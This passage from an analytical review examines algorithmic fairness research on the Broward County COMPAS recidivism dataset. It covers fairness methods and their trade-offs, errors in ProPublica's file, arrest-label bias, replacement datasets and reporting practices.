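Kher and colleagues wanted to choose among models, not to recommend one. They ranked the models by accuracy minus the gap, after multiplying the gap by a weight that the user picks. If a user counts a point of gap as equal to a point of accuracy, the best of the 18 models is the one in the fourth row, which scores 52.8 (55.9 − 3.1). Labelling nobody would score 52.9. A court that followed this measure literally would therefore use none of the models, which may be a defensible policy but is an odd result for a comparison of models.

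Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, compared several methods on the same 5,278 people, this time by the gap in true positive rates. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits, training on 80% of the people each time. The ± figures are standard deviations across the splits.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
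| AdaBoost (no fairness method) | 66.9% ± 0.9 | 18.8 ± 4.4 |
| Reweighing | 66.2% ± 1.0 | 17.9 ± 4.7 |
| FairProj, loose setting | 66.9% ± 0.9 | 18.8 ± 4.4 |
| FairProj, tight setting | 66.0% ± 1.1 | 16.9 ± 4.6 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 58.6% ± 1.7 | 5.0 ± 3.8 |

Exponentiated gradient, which Alekh Agarwal and others introduced in 2018, is a leading method of the second kind. It treats training as a game with two alternating moves. One fits a classifier to make few mistakes, and the other raises the penalty on whichever fairness condition the classifier violates most. The moves repeat until the conditions nearly hold. On the Broward data, the method closed almost the whole gap but lowered accuracy by 8 points. The remaining 5-point gap may be mostly chance. Each test group contained only about 330 Black and 165 white reoffenders, so even a model with no real gap would show one of about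 4 points on average.

FairProj is Asiaee and Aryan's own method. AdaBoost builds a model from up to 100 one-question rules, and before training each rule it puts more weight on the people the earlier rules misclassified. FairProj adjusts those weights before the rule is trained, to keep the total on Black reoffenders close to the total on white reoffenders. The loose setting allowed the two totals to differ by up to 25% of all the weight. In ProPublica's tables, Black reoffenders outnumber white ones by a number equal to only 15% of all defendants, so the starting weights already met the constraint, and the results in the table are identical to plain AdaBoost's.

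The tight setting did constrain the classifier, but it still achieved little. By contrast, on the census data, FairProj cut the gap from 18.5 points to 2.9 and lowered accuracy by about five points. Asiaee and Aryan suggest that the facts that predict recidivism are more closely tied to race than the facts that predict income are to sex. That seems right, and it is a reason not to expect a method that works well on one standard dataset to work well on another.

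### Adjusting the labels by lot

The leading method for changing the output comes from Hardt and colleagues. It does not change the model, and it needs only each person's label, race and, for past cases, outcome. As Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) describe it in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, the method uses four probabilities and a biased coin. Each combination of race and original label has its own probability of receiving the higher-risk label, and the coin flip assigns the final label. A linear program, which is a standard optimisation method, finds the four probabilities that make both error rates equal across the races with as few mistakes as possible.

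ProPublica's tables contain everything needed to apply it to COMPAS. Black defendants start with higher values of both the false positive rate (44.8% against 23.5%) and the true positive rate (72.0% against 52.3%). The best solution removes the label from a share *a* of the Black defendants who have it and gives it to a share *b* of the white defendants who do not. The two rates are equal when

0.448 × (1 − a) = 0.235 + 0.765 × b

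0.720 × (1 − a) = 0.523 + 0.477 × b

The solution is *a* = 0.145 and *b* = 0.194. The county would relabel a random 14.5% of the higher-risk Black defendants as low risk and a random 19.4% of the low-risk white defendants as higher risk.

| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 38% | 23% | 38% |
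| Reoffenders labelled higher risk | 72% | 62% | 52% | 62% |
| Higher-risk people who reoffended | 63% | 63% | 59% | 51% |
| Low-risk people who reoffended | 35% | 40% | 29% | 29% |
| Correct labels | 64% | 62% | 67% | 62% |

ProPublica's standard now holds exactly, but overall accuracy falls from 65.1% to 61.6%. The "higher risk" label also no longer means the same thing for both races, since the recorded reoffending rate among defendants who receive it is 63% for Black defendants and 51% for white defendants. Under the 2016 theorem, such a gap is unavoidable when base rates differ.

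The change removes the higher-risk label from 316 Black defendants, of whom 117 did not reoffend and 199 did, and gives it to 311 white defendants, of whom 221 did not reoffend and 90 did. The net effect is that 104 more people who did not reoffend are labelled higher risk, and 109 more reoffenders are labelled low risk. About 70% of the gap in false positive rates closes because the rate rises for white defendants, and only 30% because it falls for Black defendants.

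The lottery is also hard to defend to the person who loses it. Of two white men with the same record and a decile score of 1, one could get the higher-risk label because of a random number. Hardt and colleagues show how to start from the score instead, setting a cutoff for each group and randomizing only where no pair of cutoffs gives equal rates. That would mostly change the labels of people near the middle of the scale. Both versions need the defendant's race at the time of the decision, so they face the same constitutional problem as separate cutoffs.

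Equal opportunity, the weaker standard, requires only equal false positive rates. The most accurate way to meet it changes no Black defendant's label, so no Black defendant is better off. It gives the higher-risk label to 28% of the white defendants who had been labeled low-risk, which raises the white false positive rate to 45%, equal to the Black rate. Accuracy is 62.0%.

That answer depends on counting both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If wrongly labelling a harmless person counts as even 12% worse than missing a reoffender, the best solution switches to the opposite extreme, in which white defendants keep their labels and 48% of the higher-risk Black defendants lose theirs. A small change in this weighting, which no data can settle, therefore determines whether the county achieves equality by harming one group or by sparing the other. Reporting only accuracy and the gap would hide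 this, because both solutions bring the gap to zero.

Hardt and colleagues argue that under their standard, poor predictions harm the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve them. The argument fits their example of credit scores, since a lender that approves the wrong people loses money. It fits Broward much less well, because the harm there falls on the 221 white defendants and any victims of the 199 Black reoffenders now rated low risk. The sheriff's office would be affected only indirectly.

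The calculation also assumes that the records have each person's race right, and the Broward records use the sheriff's classification. Awasthi and colleagues proved that even if race is sometimes wrong in the data used to set the four chances, the adjusted labels are no more unequal than the original ones. This holds as long as the mistakes are not too common and, among people of the same race and outcome, are unrelated to the label. More mistakes weaken the adjustment, because they make the original labels look fairer than they are.

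Meeting Northpointe's standard reduces accuracy much less. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* began with labels that were based on COMPAS deciles and were right for 66.3% of people. Of those labelled likely to reoffend, 68% of Black and 66% of white defendants did. Of those labelled unlikely to reoffend, 36% of Black and 33% of white defendants did. Making both pairs of rates equal lowered accuracy only to 65.6%. A small loss is to be expected, since the deciles already came close to the standard. Most of the difference in error rates between the two groups remained.

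### What one point is worth

Papers often present a new method as better because it is one percentage point more accurate than its rivals with a similar gap between groups, or one or two points fairer with similar accuracy. In a test group of 2,112 people, a one-point gain in accuracy means about 21 more people are classified correctly.

This evidence doesn't show which of Kher's four standard models is the most accurate, because chance alone can easily produce the differences between them. If a model's true accuracy is 67%, its measured accuracy on 2,112 random defendants will typically be off by about one percentage point, and by more than two in one test out of twenty. The gap in the share labelled likely to reoffend has a typical error of about two points, because it compares two smaller groups.

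Testing two models on the same defendants makes them easier to compare, because only the defendants on whom they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that two models disagree on 5% of the test group, or 106 people, and the better one is correct on 21 more of them than the other. A lead that large would be unlikely if the models were equally good (p ≈ 0.04). If they disagree on 10%, the same lead would not be unusual (p ≈ 0.15). Readers therefore need to know how often the models disagreed, which a table of accuracies doesn't show.

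Asiaee and Aryan repeated their experiment on ten splits of the data, which shows some of the noise. Reweighing lowered the average gap by 0.9 points, while the gap of a single method moved by more than 4 points from one split to the next. But the ten splits reuse the same 5,278 people, so they cannot show how results would change with new defendants. *Synthetic Data Augmentation*, which adds artificial defendants to the training data, has a setting that accepts a further change if it improves the estimated gap by 0.3 points. Because that estimate is based on only a few thousand real people, some of those improvements are bound to be due to chance.

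The file's popularity makes this worse. If twenty equally good methods were each tested on a different random group of 2,112 defendants, the best would on average look almost two percentage points more accurate than the typical one. Researchers have tried far more than twenty methods on the Broward file, and they are more likely to publish the ones that scored best.

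## Errors in the Broward file and the case against using it

Small differences measured on the Broward file could be due to chance. They are also suspect because the file includes 998 people who should not be in it, all of whom reoffended. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did this work independently, found them in 2019 by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores.

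### Reoffenders without two years of follow-up

ProPublica's criminal records stop at 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The reporters kept a defendant in the file if he had spent two years out of custody or had reoffended within two years. Defendants scored after 1 April 2014 could meet only the second condition, so all of those in the file are reoffenders. Someone scored in October 2014, for example, stayed in the file if he reoffended that winter but dropped out if he had no new offence.

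Removing these 998 people leaves 6,216, of whom 2,253 reoffended, and lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. As a check, Barenstein estimated the two-year rate from a survival curve for 10,331 people and got 34%. The mistake does not affect ProPublica's own survival model, which accounted for shorter follow-up.

The mistake has the same effect as sampling too many reoffenders. The false positive rate depends only on non-reoffenders, and the same 3,963 are in both versions of the file, so it stays at 32.3%. The false negative rate depends only on reoffenders, and it barely changes because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others (37.6% of them had a low score, compared with 37.3%). Predictive values depend on both groups, so they do change. Dropping the 998 extra reoffenders removes 623 correct higher-risk labels and no wrong ones, which lowers the positive predictive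 value from 61% to 52%.

These are the corrected tables by race.

| Black defendants | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Reoffended | 375 | 969 | 1,344 |
| All | 1,365 | 1,774 | 3,139 |

| White defendants | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| Reoffended | 314 | 330 | 644 |
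| All | 1,453 | 679 | 2,132 |

The main measures change as follows.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Higher-risk people who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low-risk people who reoffended | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
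| Share labelled higher risk | 59% | 57% | 35% | 32% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds after the corrections, because the error rates are as unequal as before. The conflict that the 2016 proofs describe also remains, because the corrected base rates differ by about 13 percentage points.

Northpointe's position is weaker because the gap in positive predictive value grows from four points to six, which is too large to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.01), and more than half of the white defendants with the higher-risk label did not reoffend. Both Northpointe and Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp had used ProPublica's data without noticing the problem.

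The corrected data also undercut ProPublica's July 2016 argument that the "higher risk" label was too broad for Black defendants and too narrow for white ones. In those data, COMPAS labelled 32% of white defendants higher risk and 30% of white defendants reoffended, so the label was not too narrow for them.

The correction most affects COMPAS's apparent lead over calling everyone low risk. In the original file, COMPAS's labels were right for 65% of people, and calling everyone low risk would have been right for 55%. In the corrected file, the figures are 66% and 64%. Dressel and Farid tested the crowd and the two-input formula on people from the uncorrected file, so their leads are probably also much smaller than they seemed. The score still ranks people about as well as before, since the AUC hardly changes. But a cutoff of 5 is too low if a higher-risk label is supposed to mean that a person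 will probably reoffend, because Barenstein estimates that reoffenders start to outnumber non-reoffenders at a decile of about 7.

### Other errors, and facts from the future

Barenstein lists several smaller problems. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, so most people in the file appear one to three years older than they were when scored. That matters for any model that treats a 20-year-old differently from a 21-year-old, as the CORELS rule list does. The reporters also left out the last 756 people in their numbered list of defendants, for no apparent reason. Another 688 people had more than one score date, and it is unclear how ProPublica chose between them. Someone who moved to another state and was arrested there may count as not reoffending.

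The follow-up mistake can also cause *leakage*, in which a model learns from information that nobody would have when making a real prediction. A model given the date of the score would learn that everyone in the file scored after 1 April 2014 reoffends. It would then be right about 998 people, or 14% of the file, without using any other information about them.

Researchers have introduced other leaks themselves. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) gives its model the number of days each person spent in jail, which a judge at the first hearing could not know. It also gives the model the COMPAS decile, so the model partly reuses Northpointe's prediction. The paper wrongly describes the file as the data used to train COMPAS.

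The Broward file lacks the answers about work, schooling and drugs. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that recent circumstances predict reoffending as well as criminal history does. Researchers cannot use a file made up mostly of criminal history to test whether a model based on those circumstances would be fairer.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Bao and colleagues, who include computer scientists, psychologists and a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that researchers should stop using the file as a general test of fairness methods. Correcting ProPublica's mistakes would not answer most of their objections, which apply to any data of this kind.

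Their first objection is that an arrest or charge is a poor measure of whether someone committed a crime. American courts accept few reasons for holding someone before trial, mainly preventing flight and violent crime. The outcome usually used from the Broward file is any new charged offence, which is far broader. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, both the outcome and the count of prior offences will be skewed. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who thought that three past arrests meant little if the man was Black, because police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things.

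For violent crime, there is evidence on the size of the problem, and it points in an unexpected direction. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. These are the shares that led to an arrest:

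| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Police arrested white offenders at a higher rate, so arrest records would understate violence by Black offenders relative to white ones. Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

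Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The data also exclude crimes the police never learned of, count most Hispanic people as white, and do not cover Florida. Since the Broward file comes from a single county, the small gaps within cities are probably a better guide to it than the overall 14-point gap.

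Police often find drug and traffic offences by looking for them, and Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences. The main outcome in the Broward file combines them with violent offences, so nobody can tell from existing research whether that outcome overstates or understates reoffending by Black defendants relative to white defendants.

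Comparing people with similar records does not solve the problem. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) found only modest bias in risk tools when it matched people on their arrests, then explained why that result could mislead. If police make an arrest for one in five offences by one group and one in ten by another, a person with two arrests will have committed about 10 offences on average in the first group and 20 in the second. The study used national surveys of crime victims and drug users to estimate how many offences each group commits per arrest.

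### Recorded race and time in custody

Officials, not the defendants, decided which race to record. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers' designations were inconsistent for everyone except people they classified as Black. The Broward file also treats Hispanic as a race, so a white Hispanic defendant can be listed as white or Hispanic, but not both.

*WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023) found that about 5% of defendants in Wisconsin court records appeared as white in one case and as another race in another. An error rate like that would not produce the 21-point gap in false positive rates in Broward, but it could easily matter when a paper reports an improvement of one or two points.

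Detention causes a different problem, because a person in jail has little chance to commit a new offence in the community. ProPublica dealt with this by requiring non-reoffenders to have spent two years out of custody, which removed those held the longest. Barenstein's plots imply that about one in ten non-reoffenders failed this condition even when they were scored early enough to meet it, before mid-January 2014. If judges detained Black defendants more readily than white ones, the people left in the file are not comparable samples of the two groups.

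Custody can also change what people do afterwards. Barenstein cites a study by Cowgill, which found that judges sometimes used COMPAS scores to guide bail decisions and that those decisions influenced later reoffending. To that extent, the scores helped cause the outcome that researchers use to check them. The two-year follow-up also runs past the end of many cases, so the file does not isolate the pretrial period, which a judge deciding on release has to consider.

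### A label that nobody can check

Recorded recidivism misses undetected crime, and researchers have no better label to check it against. Many other fields do have one. For example, a pathologist can examine tissue to see whether a scan was right about a tumour. Some papers overlook this problem, such as *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), which uses recorded recidivism "as ground truth".

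The corrected tables show how much errors in the records could matter. Suppose that the records miss some reoffenders, that nobody was wrongly charged, and that COMPAS labelled the missed reoffenders higher risk as often as recorded reoffenders of the same race. Then some of the apparent false positives are correct labels for people who reoffended but were never caught.

| Share of reoffenders recorded | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white |
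| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 45% | 23% |
| 80% of Black, 80% of white | 39% | 20% |
| 80% of Black, 60% of white | 39% | 12% |
| 60% of Black, 80% of white | 18% | 20% |

The real gap in false positive rates is wider than ProPublica reported if police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, but it is narrower and could disappear if they catch Black reoffenders less often. The last row is an extreme case, since it implies that 71% of the Black defendants reoffended. But its ratio of 60 to 80 matches the ratio of the overall arrest rates for violence in the 16 states, 42% and 56%.

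A fairness method that equalises the recorded rates could therefore make the real rates less equal. Bao and colleagues cite work by Jialu Wang and others showing that enforcing fairness on labels whose errors differ by group can harm both accuracy and fairness. Asking people confidentially whether they have reoffended improves the measurement, but ProPublica did not have this data.

### From a test file to a courtroom

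Bao and colleagues' last main objection is that readers may take a better result on the file for a step towards fairer courts. A fairer prediction changes little if officials ignore it or use it in ways its designers didn't intend. They cite research in which the estimated chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. Cook County, Illinois, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2015 and recommended detention for people with the highest scores, although the tool's guidelines say never to use it that way. Some studies also suggest that judges depart from a tool's recommendation more often when the defendant is Black.

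Bao and colleagues argue that choosing to predict crime is also a moral choice, because it favours locking people up to prevent offences over rehabilitating them. Researchers who take the task from an earlier paper may never consider this. Some also get basic facts about the justice system wrong. Bao and colleagues mention a published experiment that treats being granted bail as the good outcome, although many people stay in jail because they cannot pay it.

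Bao and colleagues blame the way computer science conferences work. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add experiments that reviewers ask for, which favours any free dataset with a column for race, and reviewers may reject a paper that leaves out the usual benchmark. They would prefer reviewers to ask for well-designed simulations, where the researcher sets the rules and so knows who really reoffended.

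This objection is weaker than the others when a paper claims only to have tested an algorithm. Equalising error rates on the Broward file is a mathematical task, and a method can fail at it whatever the labels mean. Success shows only that the method can do this on one small table.

### The case for keeping it

The file's defenders can point out that it is free and contains real people's scores. Most criminal justice data are much harder to get. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may spend years building relationships to gain access, and Ash and colleagues paid $12,500 for a year's access to Wisconsin's court records. No other dataset in this dispute lets outsiders compare COMPAS scores with what happened next. Fabris and colleagues call the file "extremely useful" for drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, though they see limits to using it as a benchmark for all kinds of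 studies.

Zehlike and colleagues accepted Bao's criticisms but kept the file so that readers could compare their method with the earlier results it built on. They presented the experiment only as a technical comparison and warned that reliable ground truth was unavailable. This use is reasonable, but the comparison works only if both papers prepare the data in the same way.

In a 2024 review, Simson and colleagues looked at 69 publications that used the COMPAS data. Only 59 gave enough information to work out how they had handled race, and those 59 used eight different approaches. Just one kept every racial group as recorded.

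To test the effect of such choices, they prepared another popular dataset, on a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, in the seven ways they had found in published papers, and ranked 13 models on each version. The rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The rankings by equalized odds had an average correlation of 0.04, so a model that looked fairest in one version could be among the least fair in another. They did not repeat this test on the Broward file, but preparing that file involves many of the same choices.

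Another defence is that researchers can model the file's faults. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) studies the unreliable label itself by combining real rearrests with simulated reoffences. It shows that the assumed link between the two affects which facts a risk model should include. But someone still has to choose the assumptions, and the table above shows how much a plausible choice can change the result.

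### Replacements, and what researchers use in 2026

The closest replacement is WCLD, the Wisconsin dataset that Ash and colleagues built. It has 1,476,967 criminal cases from 2000 to 2018, with details of the offence, sentence, neighbourhood, county and judge. Hispanic defendants account for 101,607 of the cases and Native American defendants for 63,862, whereas the usual sample of ProPublica's data has 509 Hispanic people and 11 Native American people.

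Boosted trees were right in 66% of the Wisconsin cases, about the same as the best models in Broward. But the false positive rate was only three points higher for Black defendants (25%) than for white ones (22%), so a gap of around 20 points is not a general feature of recidivism data. Native American defendants had the highest rate, at 33%, a problem that would not show up in the Broward file because it includes too few of them.

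WCLD does not solve the deeper problems. It counts new cases in Wisconsin courts, so it misses undetected crimes and offences in other states. It has no jail records, and Ash and colleagues treat the outcome as unknown for anyone sentenced to more than 180 days, which affects 13% of cases with Black defendants and 7% of those with white defendants. They used GPT-4 to identify violent offences, and it sometimes labelled the same charge differently. The dataset also has no COMPAS scores, so it can replace the Broward file for testing new models but not for studying COMPAS.

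Researchers who only need a table of people and outcomes can use data from outside criminal justice. Folktables, which Frances Ding and others released in 2021, offers five prediction tasks from American census data, covering income, employment, health coverage, commuting and housing. A toolkit by A. Feder Cooper and others makes records of mortgage applications easier to use. These datasets are far larger than the Broward file, so chance affects results less, but a method that works on income data may not work on reoffending data.

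*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach with FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that prepares them in a documented way. The researchers ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected group. No method was consistently best, and many changed the results by no more than one percentage point. This is good evidence against recommending a method because it did well on one dataset. However, for two-group tests, FairGround merges smaller groups into one by default, a practice that some of the same researchers had criticised a year earlier, though users can change this setting.

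Researchers' use of the COMPAS data has changed only a little. Simson's 2024 review found the data in 25% of experiments published up to mid-2021 and in 12.5% of a smaller sample from two 2023 conferences, where Folktables was more common. But *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) still counted 30 studies that used the COMPAS data, compared with 48 that used the Adult census data, and no newer dataset appeared in more studies than COMPAS.

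Recent papers rarely mention the criticisms when they introduce the data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) calls the file one of several "well-established" benchmarks, and *FairRF* (2026) calls it widely adopted. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that such datasets "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning", though Barenstein had shown otherwise six years earlier. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) names the file it used, which is the one with the 998 extra reoffenders. The packaged version that Elzayn and Goldin used drops incomplete rows, but that does not correct the error in the follow-up period.

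### What a careful user should report

A paper that uses the file should name the version and state whether it drops everyone scored after 1 April 2014. Many earlier papers kept these people, so reporting results with and without them would allow comparison with that work and show whether the comparison depends on the mistake. The paper should also give the accuracy of predicting that nobody will reoffend, since that baseline rises by nine percentage points after the correction.

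Simson and colleagues recommend that a study state which outcome the model predicts, which facts it uses and which groups it treats as protected, and that the code that prepares the data be published. Half of the 262 prediction experiments they reviewed did not make clear which facts the model used. Authors who use the Broward file should also explain when each fact became known, which would expose leaks such as time in jail. They should also report how many people they removed or merged into another group because of their recorded race.

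Studies that train models on the COMPAS data should report the range of their results as well as the average. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on the data had very different error rates for the same group, and that averaging many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3%. That small gap is hard to reconcile with the gap of about 20 points in COMPAS's own labels, so the finding is better evidence for reporting many runs than for treating the gap as an accident.

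Researchers who use the Broward file should call the outcome a recorded charge and show how their main result changes if police recorded different shares of reoffending by Black and white defendants. If a method narrows the racial gap only when the records are equally complete for both groups, readers need to know that before anyone proposes using it in court.
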